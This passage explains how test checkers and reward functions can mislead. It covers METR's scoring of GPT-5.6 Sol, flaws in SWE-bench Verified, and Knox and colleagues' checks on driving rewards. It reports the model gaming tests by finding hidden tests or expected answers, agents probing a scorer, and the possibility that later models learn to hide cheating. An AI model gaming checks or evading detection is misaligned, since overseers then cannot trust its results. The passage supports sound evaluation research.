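A checker's result can also differ from a person's judgment of what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

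METR calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found out about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same basic software. The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

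| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The same results therefore put the time horizon below this task length under the first rule, above it under the second, and at it under the third.

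None of the three rules is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures an ability the tasks weren't meant to test. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied partly on other test results, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

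The rules of chess settle whether a game was played legitimately, but METR had to decide which methods were legitimate. It believes that the wording of the instructions also influences how often models cheat. Its estimate also depends on catching the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as an honest success. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If later models appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

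An agent can even focus on the scorer itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Errors in a checker can also penalize honest work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, writes a repair without seeing the tests, and gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 older problems, because many of the original tests were unfair.

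OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which the company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required details of one particular solution. One test looked for a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected many working repairs.
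- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covered only one of them, and the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages come to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. The share among the other 362 problems could well be lower, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that were difficult for its model.

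Higher scores partly measured memory, because the leading models that OpenAI checked had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training. A model that remembered the original repair could use the name that the narrow tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought included an unstated detail that the model remembered from a later version of the software.

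If developers used such tests as rewards, training would favour whatever helped a model guess the hidden details and penalise some good repairs. It would be like playing chess under a rule that checkmate counts only when a knight delivers it, when the players don't know the rule.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The Decoder later reported that the company had withdrawn the recommendation after finding that about 30% of those tasks were flawed too. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels the older set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. These were some of the most widely used tests in the field, and experienced programmers needed several rounds of review to find the faults.

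### Checking a reward before anyone trains on it

A reviewer can look for mistakes in an explicitly written reward function without waiting for an agent to exploit them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tried this on 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. They studied ten in detail, often after writing to the researchers, and developed eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

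| What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for how to drive instead of for good results | 13 of 19 publications clearly had them |
| A worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of the 9 reward functions they could test preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes that a trained agent exploits | No disastrous ones, perhaps because designers had already removed them |
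| Missing considerations | A reward may ignore, for example, passenger comfort |
| The same result counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs can overlap |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete descriptions | Only 1 of the 10 publications studied in detail gave a full one |

The first check concerns rewards such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. These usually match good driving, but the lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designers can add hints safely if the added terms leave the best behaviour unchanged, like the potential-based terms that Ng, Harada and Russell studied. Eight of the 13 publications were among the ten studied in detail, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

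The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a car earns one point for each percent of a 10-kilometre route and loses points for a crash. A complete trip earns 100 points, and staying parked earns nothing. If the penalty is 20 points, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying parked.

A larger penalty reverses that preference, but the car may still take far too many risks. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

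$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With a penalty of 150, a trip that ends in a crash halfway has a total reward of −100, and the equation gives $p = 0.5$. One crash for every successful trip, or one every 15 kilometres, is then acceptable under the reward function.

| Crash penalty | Total for a crash halfway | Crash rate at which driving equals staying parked |
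|---|---|---|
| 20 | +30 | Prefers even a certain crash |
| 150 | −100 | One every 15 km |
| 10,050 | −10,000 | One every 1,005 km |
| 10,000,050 | −10,000,000 | About one every million km |

Knox and colleagues compared such figures with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver would cause. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

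Designers have a practical reason for small crash penalties. A car that is still learning crashes often, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to set off. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward function reflects what people want.

Their own attempt to write a good reward function ran into trouble with the simplest term, progress along the route. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops passengers halfway earns the same average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before they begin. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Official measurements have similar problems. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far they travel between disengagements, when the car's automatic mode switches off or a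 safety driver takes over. Safety drivers could improve this figure by taking over less often, but that might lead to more collisions.

An explicit reward function lets a reviewer invent a trip that no car has made, calculate its score and find the term responsible for a mistake. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what it should be, but they think their checks could partly test one. The supervisor of the complaints agent could write an honest refusal and a friendly letter containing a false promise, then compare the reward model's scores. She only needs to know that the second letter is worse. If the model scores that letter higher, she has found a fault before the agent sends anything.

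But unlike a driving reward, the reward model would have no term for her to correct. The developers would have to train it on more examples and repeat the comparison. If the model passes, she knows only that it ranked that pair correctly. An agent that compares thousands of drafts may still find a kind of misleading letter she didn't think to write.
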